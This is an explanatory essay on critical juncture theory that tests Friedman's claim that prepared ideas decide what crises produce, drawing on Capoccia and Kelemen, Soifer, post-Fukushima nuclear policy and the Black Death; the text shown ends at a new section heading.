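# Critical junctures: how brief openings in history produce lasting institutions, and how far preparation decides the result

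## What a critical juncture is

A critical juncture is a period when the usual constraints on changing institutions loosen for a while, and what people choose can stay in place for decades afterwards. An institution here is a lasting set of rules or an organisation that shapes what people can do, such as a constitution, a treaty, a law or an agency. Most institutions change little for long stretches. Critical juncture theory, a body of work in political science and sociology, studies where lasting institutions come from. It also bears on the practical question of what decides which change comes when a crisis makes large change possible.

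### Friedman's answer, read two ways

The best-known answer comes from Milton Friedman, an economist who argued for smaller government, in his 1982 preface to a reissue of *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He thought governments had enormous inertia and that only a crisis, real or perceived, produced real change. When a crisis comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around." He saw the job of people like him as developing alternatives and keeping them available "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable." His opponents have also taken up the idea. In Pluralistic's *Ideas Lying Around* (2023), the writer Cory Doctorow calls Friedman a monster and a crank but accepts his claim.

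But "depend on" can be read in two ways. The strong preparation claim is that what people prepared before a crisis determines what governments adopt during it. The weak preparation claim is that preparation affects which options are available in a crisis, but not which of them anyone chooses. Suppose an observer listed every worked-out proposal in circulation on the eve of a crisis. If the strong claim is right, the list (perhaps with a note on how well developed each proposal is) should be enough to predict which one is adopted. If only the weak claim is right, the list gives the candidates, but the observer also needs to know who holds power, what they want and whom they have to bargain with.

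Friedman's preface supports both readings. The word "inevitable" fits the strong one, but a few lines earlier he says more modestly that books like his "keep options open until circumstances make change necessary." He also writes that experience, not such books, changed American opinion, and points out that Barry Goldwater lost overwhelmingly in 1964 and Ronald Reagan won overwhelmingly in 1980 with essentially the same programme. If he is right that the programmes were essentially the same, they cannot explain why the results differed.

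Friedman's own tally also weakens the strong claim. The book listed fourteen government activities that he considered unjustified, among them tariffs, price supports and the peacetime draft. Two decades later only the draft had ended, and he did not regard that victory as final. His proposals to end the other thirteen had been available throughout the Vietnam War and the inflation of the 1970s. A defender could reply that the right crisis had not yet come for them, and that Friedman was writing early in Reagan's first term. But if a crisis counts as the right one only when the prepared plan wins, the claim can never be proved wrong. Testing it requires a way to recognise an opening without reference to who won, which scholars of critical junctures have been trying to supply.

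### Long stability, short openings

These scholars use "institution" broadly. In the handbook chapter *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia applies the term to organisations, formal rules and public policies, and to larger arrangements such as an entire political regime.

An old decision can still matter long afterwards because of path dependence, a process in which an early choice becomes steadily harder to reverse. The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated it with an island where cars have just arrived and some drivers keep to the left while others keep to the right. As more drivers choose one side, everyone else has more reason to join them, so a small early lead grows until the whole island drives on that side, even if nobody thinks it is the better one. Political scientists adopted the idea from economics because it explained how a choice could outlast the people and pressures behind it, although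 constitutions and pension systems involve more varied mechanisms than Arthur's island.

Path dependence and occasional openings together imply long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, trace this idea to the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote of historical "switchmen" that select the tracks along which action then runs. Karl Polanyi, in his 1944 history of the market economy, distinguished "critical periods" from the "connecting stretches of time" between them. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed punctuated equilibrium, the view that evolution happens in short bursts separated by long periods of little change, and many social scientists found the metaphor attractive.

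Capoccia acknowledges that the idea of a critical juncture does not fit every case. Kathleen Thelen and others have documented many cases in which people transformed an institution gradually, through small additions and reinterpretations, without any juncture. The idea also fits poorly where officials seldom enforce formal rules, or where they replace them every few years. Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo argue that people in such places have little reason to build skills and organisations around the rules, so the rules remain easy to overturn. Whoever wins a struggle over institutional design there may soon have to fight it again. The choices made in an opening are therefore worth studying mainly where they are likely to last.

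### From explaining results to asking what was open

The modern research began with party systems. Lipset and Rokkan (1967), in *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, asked why Western European democracies had such different sets of parties. They looked to "crucial junctures" far back in each nation's history, and much of their account concerns two upheavals. The National Revolution, as they called it, set the central state against culturally distinct regions and against the Church, most bitterly over who would control the schools. The Industrial Revolution set landed interests against industrial entrepreneurs, and workers against employers. These four lasting conflicts, or cleavages, did not automatically produce parties. Working-class parties appeared in every European country that industrialised, but separate farmers' parties took hold only where cultural hostility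 between town and country intensified the economic conflict, as in the Nordic countries.

The parties lasted once they had formed. *Party systems and voter alignments* (2017) quotes the sentence that made the study famous, in which Lipset and Rokkan say that the party systems of the 1960s still reflected, with few exceptions, the cleavages of the 1920s. Many of the party organisations were older than most of the people voting for them. The claim that party systems had stayed fixed in this way became known as the freezing hypothesis. It offered a kind of explanation in which a present arrangement has a cause that dates back decades and has long since stopped operating. Lipset and Rokkan wrote of "decisions and developments" at the junctures, but they told the story almost entirely through large social forces and said little about who decided what or whether anyone could have decided otherwise.

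Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier turned the idea into a general framework. They studied labour in eight Latin American countries, and treated as the juncture the period in which each state first made a sustained attempt to legalise unions and shape a labour movement. The state apparatus led this process in some countries and a political party led it in others, and the Colliers traced later differences between the countries' political regimes to that contrast. In *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, the framework chapter of their book, Collier and Collier (1991) set out the sequence: antecedent conditions (the circumstances that existed beforehand), then a cleavage or crisis that triggers the juncture, then a legacy. They asked what first produces the legacy, what keeps reproducing it and how long it lasts, and they insisted that every legacy eventually ends. Roberts (2017),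 in *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, recalls a 1994 graduate seminar that finished in a vigorous debate over whether the legacies in the book, among them populism and state-led development, had already ended.

The Colliers wrote that some junctures leave "considerable discretion", while in others the supposed choice is deeply embedded in what came before. James Mahoney put more weight on choice in his 2002 study of Central America. He defined a critical juncture as a point at which people choose one of two or more options supplied by earlier conditions. After the choice, he argued, it becomes progressively harder to return to the point where the alternatives were still available. A year later, Evan Lieberman made a similar argument about taxation in Brazil and South Africa. He found that decision-makers in both countries had plausible alternatives to the constitutions they adopted, and that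 with those alternatives the two would have become very different tax states.

Capoccia describes the change between 1967 and these later books as a move from an *ex post* to an *ex ante* perspective. A researcher working *ex post* starts from the known result and looks backwards for a cause. Almost any result looks inevitable this way, because the researcher examines only the path that led to it. A researcher working *ex ante* starts from the earlier date and asks which options people had then, how close they came to taking another one, and what would probably have followed if they had. Capoccia borrows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's description of this approach as the study of what happened "in the context of what could have happened." The shift also matters for Friedman's claim. Someone looking back from an adopted policy can nearly always find a person who had proposed it earlier, but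 whether the proposal decided the result depends on what other options were available at the time.

### The 2007 definition

Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) state the *ex ante* view most carefully, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*. One example they criticize is Arthur's island, where many small accidents settle which side of the road people drive on. In Europe, they point out, rulers settled much of this. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's armies carried it to much of the continent. They argue that a few influential people usually matter far more than everyone else in political openings, and that a model built on small random events hides their influence.

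They define critical junctures as "relatively short periods of time" with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest." Agents are people or organisations able to act. The duration and the probability are both relative, and it is easy to misread the definition by treating either as absolute.

"Relatively short" means short compared with the legacy. A decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome the following year. Capoccia and Kelemen's model case is Henry Ashby Turner's history of January 1933 in Germany. Turner argues that during the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor, a return to full democracy was no longer possible but a military regime still was, and the decision lay with about a dozen men. Their choices that month led to a regime that lasted twelve years. Absolute length matters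 too, because constraints tend to return, and the longer an opening lasts, the less freedom people in it are likely to have. Some well-known junctures look doubtful by this standard, including the Colliers', which lasted between nine and twenty-three years.

"Heightened probability" means that people's choices are more likely to make a difference during the period than in the years before and after it. This is not the same as change being more likely. Capoccia and Kelemen illustrate the distinction with the European Union's treaties, which gradually became something close to a constitution. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts, and that it overrides conflicting national law. These rulings were necessary to the change, but the Court had a standing interest in making them and a steady supply of cases,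 so if it had held back it might well have made them later. Its choice in 1963 therefore mattered no more than its choice in a neighbouring year would have.

Capoccia and Kelemen reach the opposite verdict on Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which lets a national court ask the European Court how to interpret European law. The negotiators could easily have left it out. Once adopted, it brought the Court a flow of cases and gave national judges and litigants their own reasons to keep using it. Other scholars, whom Capoccia and Kelemen cite, say that a low-level German customs official suggested the article and that the governments that accepted it did not foresee its effect. This makes the case an odd test of Friedman, because somebody did have an idea ready, but those who adopted it were not choosing the result it produced.

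The definition also leaves out what loosens the constraints. Hillel Soifer later separated the conditions that permit change from those that produce a particular outcome. Scholars still dispute how free people are once the constraints are loose.

### Critical for what?

A juncture is critical only for a particular institution, which Capoccia and Kelemen call the unit of analysis. The unit may be as small as one trade union or as large as a political regime. A few years that remake a country's party system may leave its form of government, or the way it deals with interest groups, unchanged. A single agency or policy can also go through a critical juncture while the rest of the country is calm. Calling a war or a crash a critical juncture is therefore incomplete without saying which institution it was critical for.

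Friedman writes of "a crisis" as if it opened everything to change at once, yet by his own count tariffs and price supports survived the years in which the draft ended. Anyone preparing a plan needs to know whether a coming crisis will make the particular rules it would replace easier to change, and general turmoil is weak evidence that it will.

### Why a tipping point does not qualify

Some sudden changes have causes that build up over years. Once the pressure crosses a threshold, the outcome changes quickly. This can look like a critical juncture because a long quiet period comes before a rapid change. Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish the two by when the probability of the outcome changed. With a cumulative cause, the probability rises steadily, so no short period stands out as the one in which a decision was especially likely to matter. They grant that someone acting just before the threshold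 might have prevented the change, but the build-up still explains why it happened.

It can be hard to tell which description fits a given case. Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which overhauled elections to Parliament, is an example. Some historians explain it by long and continuous pressure for reform, which would make it a tipping point. Thomas Ertman, whose account Capoccia summarises, disagrees. He notes that demands for parliamentary reform went back to the middle of the eighteenth century, but they rose in times of economic distress, fell in times of prosperity or national emergency, and for decades achieved nothing. He gives the decisive role to choices that a few politicians, above all Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington, made between 1827 and 1835. If demand did rise and fall this way, Ertman's account is more convincing, because the tipping-point explanation requires a steady build-up.

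An event can also combine a tipping point with a critical juncture. A slow cause may make the collapse of an old arrangement nearly certain but leave its replacement undecided. The collapse is then a tipping point, and the choice of a replacement may still be a critical juncture. That choice matters more for Friedman's question.

### Why change is not required

Under the 2007 definition, a critical juncture can end without lasting change. If people could have changed an institution and seriously considered doing so, but then restored the old arrangement, their choices mattered as much as if they had changed it. Capoccia and Kelemen call such cases near misses.

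Collier and Munck, however, define critical junctures as major episodes of institutional innovation that leave an enduring legacy, in their *Introduction to Symposium on Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (2017). A review of their 2022 volume, *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, reports the same position, that a juncture is not critical if it leaves no meaningful legacy of change beyond what would have come anyway. A practical argument for this rule is that researchers can find evidence of a legacy, whereas identifying a near miss depends on a judgement about what might have happened.

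The 2007 definition, however, is better for testing the preparation claims. A plan that was ready and got a serious hearing in an open moment, but lost, is evidence that could count against the strong claim. A researcher who counts only episodes of innovation as critical junctures will miss that plan if the old arrangement survived, and the sample will include too many of the plans that won.

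## Why a shock alone does not change an institution

The Great Depression was one of the worst economic shocks Latin America has suffered, but the Colliers, whose study of labour covers the period, concluded that it did not directly contribute to the political changes they were explaining. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, cite this as a warning against assuming that a large enough shock must produce a critical juncture. They also use separate terms for the shock and the juncture. On the account they cite, the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock, and the later remaking of American law was the critical juncture. Friedman's claim that only a crisis produces real change does not explain why so many crises produce none.

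### Loosening constraints and producing an outcome

In *What is a Critical Juncture?*, Soifer (2009) complained that scholars often used the term without working out the causal logic behind it. In his full account, published in 2012, he argues that a critical juncture needs both what he calls a permissive condition, which loosens the constraints that normally keep an institution as it is, and a productive condition, which pushes events towards a particular outcome while those constraints are loose.

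Permissive conditions come first and set the start and end of the juncture, which begins when constraints loosen and ends when they tighten again. These conditions do not determine what people do in between. A war may leave a government free to rewrite its tax laws, for instance, but whether it will tax the rich or the poor remains open. Productive conditions determine the outcome, but they cannot create the freedom to pursue it. A party with a detailed tax plan cannot enact it as long as its opponents can block it.

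Imai (2015), in *The Ontological Development of Historical Institutionalist / Comparative Historical Analysis Approaches*, classes loose constraints and a push in some direction as INUS conditions, meaning that each is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Together they are enough to change an institution, but this route to change fails if either is missing. The institution could still change by another route, such as a long series of small amendments.

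If several countries go through the same shock and have different outcomes, the shock cannot explain the difference, so researchers have to look for something that varied between the countries.

### Labour in Latin America again

Soifer applied the distinction to the Colliers' study. In all eight countries, class conflict rose in the cities and in the modern enclaves that produced exports. Workers organised, many of their organisations became radical, and insurrectional strikes broke out in several countries. Politicians began to debate the "social question" of how to accommodate this new force.

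Imai reports that Soifer treats the rise of labour as the permissive condition and the ruling oligarchies' differing responses as the productive one. In some countries the state set out to control workers, and in others a party sought their support. These responses can explain why the countries' politics later diverged, but the rise of labour cannot, because it happened in all eight.

The case also shows that a permissive condition can develop gradually. Labour movements grew over years, and the eight countries reached their junctures in three different decades. Calling the rulers' response "productive" does not explain why some chose to control the labour movement and others chose to ally with it. That choice depended partly on conditions before the opening, such as how firmly landowners controlled the countryside.

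Each condition can be present or absent, so there are four combinations, listed in the table below. Imai describes the first three, and the fourth follows from the same logic.

| Permissive condition | Productive condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | A critical juncture: the institution changes course, and the change lasts if something reinforces it afterwards |
| Present | Absent | An opening without lasting change: constraints loosen, but nobody takes the decision that would change the institution, or nobody is able to |
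| Absent | Present | No sudden break, though people working within the usual constraints may still change the institution gradually |
| Absent | Absent | The institution continues much as before |

Unlike Capoccia and Kelemen, Soifer does not count a near miss as a critical juncture, because it lacks the productive condition. But his table still includes near misses as the natural comparison for openings that led to change.

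### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan's east coast set off a tsunami that caused a severe accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. *Why do junctures become critical?* (Rinscheid, Eberlein and colleagues, 2020) examines why the accident affected nuclear policy so differently in Germany, Japan and Canada. The three countries were similar in wealth, reliance on nuclear power and capacity to cope with disasters, so these factors are unlikely to explain the difference. The study is also a chapter of Rinscheid's 2019 dissertation, *Behavioral and Institutionalist Perspectives on Preference Formation in a Contested Political Context*.

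Germany had been arguing about nuclear power for decades. Protests against reactors gained national attention in the 1970s and helped create the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1983. The Social Democrats turned against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The two parties formed a government in 1998, negotiated a phase-out with the power companies in 2000 and wrote it into law in 2002. The last plant would close in the 2020s. Conservatives and liberals still supported nuclear power, and once back in office they passed a law in October 2010 that extended the lives of all 17 reactors, although two-thirds of the public opposed the extension.

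The accident came five months later. On 14 March 2011 Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension, arguing that if the seemingly impossible could happen in a country as advanced as Japan, the situation had changed. Within three days many politicians in her own camp voiced similar doubts. She then appointed an ethics commission on energy supply, which weakened the remaining defenders of nuclear power. The heads of the utilities RWE and E.ON conceded that Fukushima had changed things but stressed that nuclear power kept electricity cheap. On 30 June parliament voted by a large majority to close every reactor by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after the government kept them running a few extra months during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

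In Japan, a close alliance of ministries, regulators, utilities and reactor manufacturers had run nuclear policy since the 1950s with little organised opposition. Critics called it the nuclear village. Prime Minister Naoto Kan had supported nuclear power, but by July 2011 he was calling for a society that could do without it. His economy minister, Banri Kaieda, wanted to make reactors safer, not phase them out, and the opposition Liberal Democratic Party worked to bring the government down. Kan got a law supporting renewable energy through parliament, but he had to resign before he could establish plans for a phase-out.

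His successor, Yoshihiko Noda, came closer. In 2012 a new economy minister, Yukio Edano, worked on an energy reform that included a gradual phase-out of nuclear power, and the ruling party endorsed it. Japan's largest business associations lobbied against any concrete measures, and Noda postponed the reform. That December the Liberal Democrats won the election on a pro-nuclear programme.

Reactors began to restart in August 2015 under stricter safety rules. In February 2025 the government adopted an energy plan that dropped its pledge to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric, which owns the Fukushima plant, restarted one of its reactors for the first time since the accident. Japanese policy supports nuclear power again, but well under half of the reactors that Japan had before the accident have restarted.

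### What the comparison found

Rinscheid and his co-authors argue that Japan lacked the "joint belief shift" needed to change its institutions, an idea they take from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper. Such a shift begins when a few well-connected people stop defending the existing rules. If enough others follow, everyone starts to expect new rules, and resistance collapses. Culpepper described this as deliberation, but Rinscheid and his co-authors think it looks more like herding, in which people copy whoever moved first before reconsidering the question for themselves.

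To trace the process, they coded 1,956 statements from 558 newspaper articles, using one newspaper in each country. For each statement they recorded the date, the speaker, the speaker's organisation, the claim, and whether the speaker accepted or rejected it. They then linked speakers who made the same claims, which let them map the rival camps before and after the accident and measure how central each person was.

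The researchers listed the ten most central German politicians who had supported the 2010 extension, and found that by 8 April all ten had publicly said that Fukushima changed the conditions for nuclear power. Among the ten most central people in the Japanese debate, only Kan had said so by the end of August. The German list contained only former supporters of the extension and the Japanese one covered a longer period, and both differences should have made the gap between the countries smaller.

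In Canada, the provincial and federal governments kept defending nuclear power. The regulator reviewed the safety of every nuclear facility, and environmental groups later gained allies in the renewable energy industry, but no central supporter of nuclear power changed sides.

Neither physical damage nor party ideology explains why the countries responded differently. Only Japan suffered damage, yet Germany made the largest change. The German politicians who had just extended the reactors' lives voted to close them, while the Japanese government that kept Japan's reactors came from a party that had hoped to reform the country's economic system.

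The explanation that Rinscheid and his co-authors prefer also has a weakness, because the condition they say produces change is very close to the change itself. Once a chancellor has suspended her own law, her ministers will probably say that conditions have changed, whatever they privately believe. The researchers do not claim to know anyone's motives, and they mention a dispute over whether Merkel had reassessed the danger of reactors or the danger of losing votes. Their data are better evidence of how quickly the German government adopted her new position than of why it did.

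The German case also fits the weak preparation claim, since a tested phase-out law was available when the opening came in 2011. Parliament chose a final date close to the one in the earlier agreement. But the same phase-out was just as well worked out in October 2010, when parliament overturned it, so the plan cannot explain why parliament rejected it then and largely restored it in 2011.

Japan is a less clear case for the strong claim. By autumn 2012 its government had proposed a nuclear phase-out with the ruling party's support, but Prime Minister Noda gave way to the business associations. The lack of a ready plan in March 2011 may therefore not fully explain why Japan kept nuclear power. Germany had both an old phase-out law and a strong anti-nuclear movement, which Japan lacked, and three countries are too few to show how much each contributed. The researchers argue that the movement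 mattered more, because even a strong Japanese prime minister would have had little support against a united pro-nuclear camp.

### How an opening closes

In Soifer's framework, an opening lasts as long as its permissive conditions. The three countries faced the same accident, but Rinscheid and his co-authors date the end of the opening differently in each. In Canada it ended after about two months, when the crisis debate faded in May 2011. In Germany it ended after less than four months, with the vote of 30 June 2011, and in Japan after 21 months, with the election of December 2012.

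Only the Canadian opening closed because the shock wore off. In Germany, parliament closed it by deciding the question, and there is little sign that the old constraints had returned by the end of June. In Japan, supporters of nuclear power restored the old constraints. The researchers expect this to happen whenever a challenge loses momentum, because defenders of the old arrangement can then press defectors to return. Kan lost his ties to powerful politicians and companies when he changed his position, and he left office within months. Under Noda, calls to restart the idle reactors became more frequent, and the business lobby blocked the last serious proposal even before the election.

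The length of an opening depends partly on what people do during it. Japan's opening lasted more than five times as long as Germany's but led to less change. This fits Capoccia and Kelemen's warning that constraints tend to return over time, since the longer opening gave more time to the opponents of reform as well as to the reformers.

An opening that closes can also leave more behind than its main result suggests. In September 2012 Japan's parliament created a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, which Rinscheid and his co-authors call a minor reform. It was minor for the question of whether Japan would keep nuclear power, but it was a considerable change in the regulation of reactor safety, and the new agency outlasted the government that created it.

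### Recognising an opening before the result is known

Like Friedman's claim, the framework can be tested only if researchers can recognise an opening from evidence that was available at the time.

Rinscheid and his co-authors used internet searches to check that people in each country had noticed the accident. Searches for terms related to nuclear power jumped in all three, peaking highest in Japan on 15 March. This evidence was available at the time and does not depend on the outcome, but it measures attention rather than how loose constraints were. Canadians paid attention too, and no central figure changed position. Perhaps Canada had an opening that nobody used, or perhaps its constraints never loosened. These possibilities fall in different rows of Soifer's table, and the search data are not enough to determine which applies to Canada.

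Journalists made a similar mistake. Within hours of the first explosion at Fukushima, the German weekly *Der Spiegel* announced "the end of the nuclear age" on its front page (Uekoetter 2012, *Fukushima and the Lessons of History*). Most countries with nuclear plants kept them, though Uekoetter notes that the magazine was right about Germany. The magazine was reacting to the size of the accident, which was the same for every country.

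A better sign of an opening is whether an institution's usual defenders turn against it. Merkel suspended her own government's law more than fifteen weeks before the final vote. In Japan, Kan first said publicly on 19 April 2011 that Fukushima had changed the conditions for nuclear power, and his party later endorsed a phase-out. The test is fair because an observer watching for such defections would have identified an opening in both countries, even though the old policy survived in Japan. The observer would still have to decide beforehand how many defections to require and how senior the defectors must be. The test also would not have shown when the openings would end.

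### When one event does both jobs

Soifer's distinction between permissive and productive conditions is easiest to apply when the two are separate, as with the rise of labour and the response of the oligarchies. It is harder to apply to a nuclear accident, which disrupts nuclear policy and is also an argument against nuclear power. Laura García-Montoya and James Mahoney, in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, accept that a single event can both allow an outcome to occur and help bring it about.

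Comparing countries can sometimes separate a shock's permissive role from its productive one. After Fukushima, the authorities in all three countries reviewed the safety of their reactors. The accident seems to have pushed governments towards these reviews almost regardless of their politics, so in this respect it was productive as well as permissive. After the same accident, however, one country phased out nuclear power and the other two continued to use it. The accident gave opponents of nuclear power an advantage in that decision, but something else determined whether they won. A researcher who looked only at Germany would have found it much harder to tell these effects apart.

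Merkel's announcement of 14 March is harder to fit into Soifer's order, in which constraints loosen first and something then produces the outcome. The governing parties' own support for nuclear power was a major constraint on German policy. Merkel loosened that constraint by breaking with that support, and in the same announcement she set the direction of the change by suspending the extension. Soifer's distinction is still useful for asking what each step contributed, but it does not always divide events neatly into two groups.

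### Structure or choice

Soifer's framework does not specify how free people are during an opening. He describes permissive conditions as loosening the constraints on "agency or contingency", meaning people's decisions or chance events. The productive condition may then be a leader's free decision or a balance of forces that left the leader few options. Collier and Munck place him among scholars who think that earlier circumstances often strongly shape critical junctures and that the degree of contingency has to be established case by case. Capoccia and Kelemen, by contrast, include the importance of people's choices in their definition of a critical juncture.

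Rinscheid and his co-authors object that Soifer leaves unclear how earlier circumstances relate to productive conditions, and gives no guidance on the part people play in producing an outcome. The objection is fair, because his framework can describe Merkel either as making a choice that another chancellor might not have made or as being forced to act by the anti-nuclear movement. To decide between the two, a researcher has to know how free she was to choose in March 2011, and much of that depended on what Germans had built and fought over during the previous forty years.

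## What is fixed before the opening

When Merkel suspended the reactor extension in March 2011, Germany already had a tested phase-out law and a strong anti-nuclear movement, and Japan had neither. According to the structural view of critical junctures, such differences largely settle the result, because a shock pushes each country in a direction its past already favoured. This view emphasises broad, impersonal circumstances, such as class alliances, religious divisions or the way a state is organised, over the decisions of particular leaders.

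### Critical antecedents

Dan Slater and Erica Simmons gave this view its best-known term, "critical antecedent", in 2010. A critical antecedent is a difference between countries that exists before a juncture they all go through and helps explain why they come out of it differently. As Capoccia reports their argument, this earlier difference combines with the choices people make during the juncture to produce the outcome.

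A critical antecedent is a condition that exists before a juncture and takes effect through it. This definition excludes most of a country's history. It leaves out features that all the countries share, since these cannot explain why the countries diverged, and differences that would have driven them apart without any shock, since explaining those does not require a juncture. The German anti-nuclear movement seems to qualify, because it could not stop the government from extending reactor lifetimes in 2010 but probably mattered a great deal after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

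Slater later applied the idea with Soifer in *The Indigenous Inheritance* (Slater and Soifer, 2020). They write that "countries are always different places" before a juncture sends them in different directions. They compare Latin America with Southeast Asia to explain differences in infrastructural power, which is a state's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory, for example by collecting taxes. The critical antecedent they identify in both regions is a sharp political division between indigenous people and others, which countries inherited at independence. This division influenced whom people saw as a threat and which social groups formed coalitions with the state.

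Such a division could plausibly help or hinder state-building. Wealthy families who fear a revolt may agree to pay for a stronger state, or they may refuse because the people they fear could someday control it. A researcher therefore cannot predict which kind of state will follow without also knowing who felt threatened, by whom, and which allies they could find.

Falleti and Lynch (2009), in *Context and causal mechanisms*, argue more generally that a causal mechanism, the process by which a cause leads to its effect, produces an outcome only by interacting with its context. They describe context as several layers of institutions, policies and background conditions that change on different schedules. The date of a shock can therefore matter as much as its size. If the Fukushima accident had happened in 2005, Germany's phase-out law would still have been in force, and Merkel would have had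 no extension to suspend.

### The Black Death in Western and Eastern Europe

The most widely read account of this kind is *Why Nations Fail* (2012), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. They ask why some societies have "inclusive" institutions, which favour growth, while others have "extractive" ones, which let a small elite live off everyone else. They define a critical juncture as a major event, or a combination of factors, that upsets the balance of political and economic power. Small differences between countries usually have little lasting effect, but during a critical juncture, in their view, those differences determine how each country responds, and the countries' institutions diverge.

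The main example in *Why Nations Fail* is the plague that reached Europe in the 1340s and killed nearly half the population. Before it, peasants in Western and Eastern Europe worked under similar conditions. According to LitCharts' study guide to the book, the difference was that Western landlords generally owned less land than Eastern ones and so had less wealth and power. After the plague, labour was scarce everywhere. In England, the Statute of Labourers of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level, but landlords and officials could not enforce it for long, and serfdom gradually disappeared. Eastern landlords consolidated their power, imposed harsher conditions on peasants and drove wages down in the 1500s, in what historians call the Second Serfdom. By 1600, peasants in the two regions worked under very different conditions.

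Economists and historians have long disagreed about whether a shortage of workers strengthens or weakens forced labor. The economist Evsey Domar expected serfdom or slavery to be more common where land was free and workers were therefore scarce. Historians such as Michael Postan argued instead that the fall in population in the fourteenth century brought down feudalism. Robert Brenner objected that population also fell in Eastern Europe, where serfdom grew stronger.

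Both effects are plausible. A scarce worker can demand better terms if he can leave for another estate or a town. But he is also worth more to his lord, who has more reason to tie him to the land and may have the power to do it. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily peasants can leave and how well landlords can stop them. Falleti and Lynch describe this interaction, and it makes the Black Death a good case for the structural view.

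The case for the particular difference that Acemoglu and Robinson chose is weaker. Any two regions differ in many small ways, and a historian who already knows that they diverged can nearly always find a difference that fits. The timing also weakens the case, because Eastern landlords drove wages down more than a century after the plague, and by then growing grain exports to the West had given them another reason to want cheap labour. *Why Nations Fail* does not settle the matter with statistics. A reply to critics, quoted in *Your Book Review Why Nations Fail* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, admits that the book leaves out the econometric evidence but claims that there is plenty of it elsewhere.

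If a juncture magnifies a difference so small that nobody at the time would have thought it important, nobody could have used that difference to predict the result. A few decisions or accidents could also have changed the result. Acemoglu and Robinson, who give the best-known structural account, seem to accept that this leaves room for choice. They write that existing institutions limit what is politically feasible in a juncture, but that its outcome is "not predetermined but contingent," meaning that people could plausibly have chosen otherwise, with a different result.

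### Why favourable conditions may not be enough

Capoccia agrees with much of this. He calls the structural studies a powerful reminder not to assume that countries were alike before a shock, and he accepts that earlier conditions limit the range of options. But he thinks people have real choices within that range, and that earlier conditions do not determine which option they choose.

Capoccia gives three reasons why conditions that favour an institution may fail to produce it. One is that no one may ever mobilise the people who would support the change. A country can have thousands of discontented voters for decades without a politician who turns them into a coalition. He cites Britain before the 1832 Reform Act as an example.

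Reformers may also try and narrowly fail. Capoccia's example comes from the American presidency. The political scientist Stephen Skowronek argued that certain presidents "reconstruct" politics. They take office as opponents of a weakened political order, change the main issue that divides the parties, and assemble a new majority. Curt Nicholls and Adam Myers reexamined the theory and found that some presidents in this position failed to do this. In those cases the reconstruction could still happen, but it took much longer.

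Finally, groups responding to each other's moves can produce an institution that none of them wanted, as Stathis Kalyvas argues happened with Western Europe's confessional parties. In such cases, knowing every group's interests beforehand would not be enough to predict the outcome.

Structuralists can reply to the first two reasons that a missing coalition or a narrow defeat also had earlier causes, such as a weak party organisation, and that a better list of antecedents would have included them. This will sometimes be true, but if researchers may add a new antecedent after every failed prediction, no outcome could count against the structural view. The third reason is harder to answer this way, because it applies even when the list of interests is complete. To predict the result, a structuralist would also need a theory of how the groups would respond to one another, which is what Capoccia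 wants researchers to study.

### Can anyone generalise about choices?

Slater and Simmons defend their emphasis on practical grounds, since political scientists want theories that apply to more than one country. Landholding, class alliances and ethnic divisions exist in many places, so researchers can compare them. A decision by Peel or Merkel happened once, and a detailed account of it may not help explain the next case. Structuralists therefore tend to treat decisions as what Kalyvas calls a "black box", studying the conditions before them and the results, but not how they are made.

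The argument is a good reason to start with structure, but it concerns what is convenient to study, and a cause can be decisive even if it is hard to generalise about. Capoccia also argues that choices can be compared. Researchers can look at how people bargain, build coalitions and respond to rivals in similar situations. The Fukushima study did something like this, and other researchers can test its claim about herding elsewhere.

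Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Slater and Simmons, unlike Capoccia and Kelemen, leave contingency out of their definition of a critical juncture. García-Montoya and Mahoney complain in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* that this literature lacks a theory of causality, so it is hard to know exactly what researchers mean when they call an event a critical juncture for some outcome.

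How much earlier conditions matter probably differs from case to case. In *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, Dunning (2017) recommends methods that can detect either tight constraint on the outcome or real openness. He criticises what he calls the inevitability framework, which holds that it makes no sense to speak of probabilities in a single past case. Mahoney had defended this position in 2008, writing that the real probability of an outcome is either 1 or 0, since it either happened or did not. Dunning replies that people routinely judge past events by how likely they were. Commanders reviewing successful military missions, for example, distinguish those that were fairly likely to succeed from those that had a high risk of failure. Students of critical junctures do the same. In the Colliers' book, Dunning counted thirteen uses of "likely" and ten of "more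 likely" in claims about events.

If it makes sense to assign probabilities to historical outcomes, the two sides disagree about how much earlier conditions change those probabilities. An observer who knew everything about a country's institutions, classes and parties on the eve of a shock could be nearly certain of the outcome in some cases, but could only narrow it to two or three possibilities in others. The Black Death and Fukushima comparisons both show that earlier conditions can greatly change the odds, but neither shows that they usually decide the outcome.

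Structuralists think much of the outcome depends on who held power before the shock. Capoccia thinks it also depends on what powerful people did once constraints loosened. Neither side thinks that whichever plan happened to be ready decides the outcome. If a prepared plan matters, it has to work through one of these two factors.

### Three things a prepared plan can do

A prepared plan is a worked-out proposal that existed before the shock that made its adoption possible. It can make an option available, make that option more likely to be chosen, and affect how long the result lasts.

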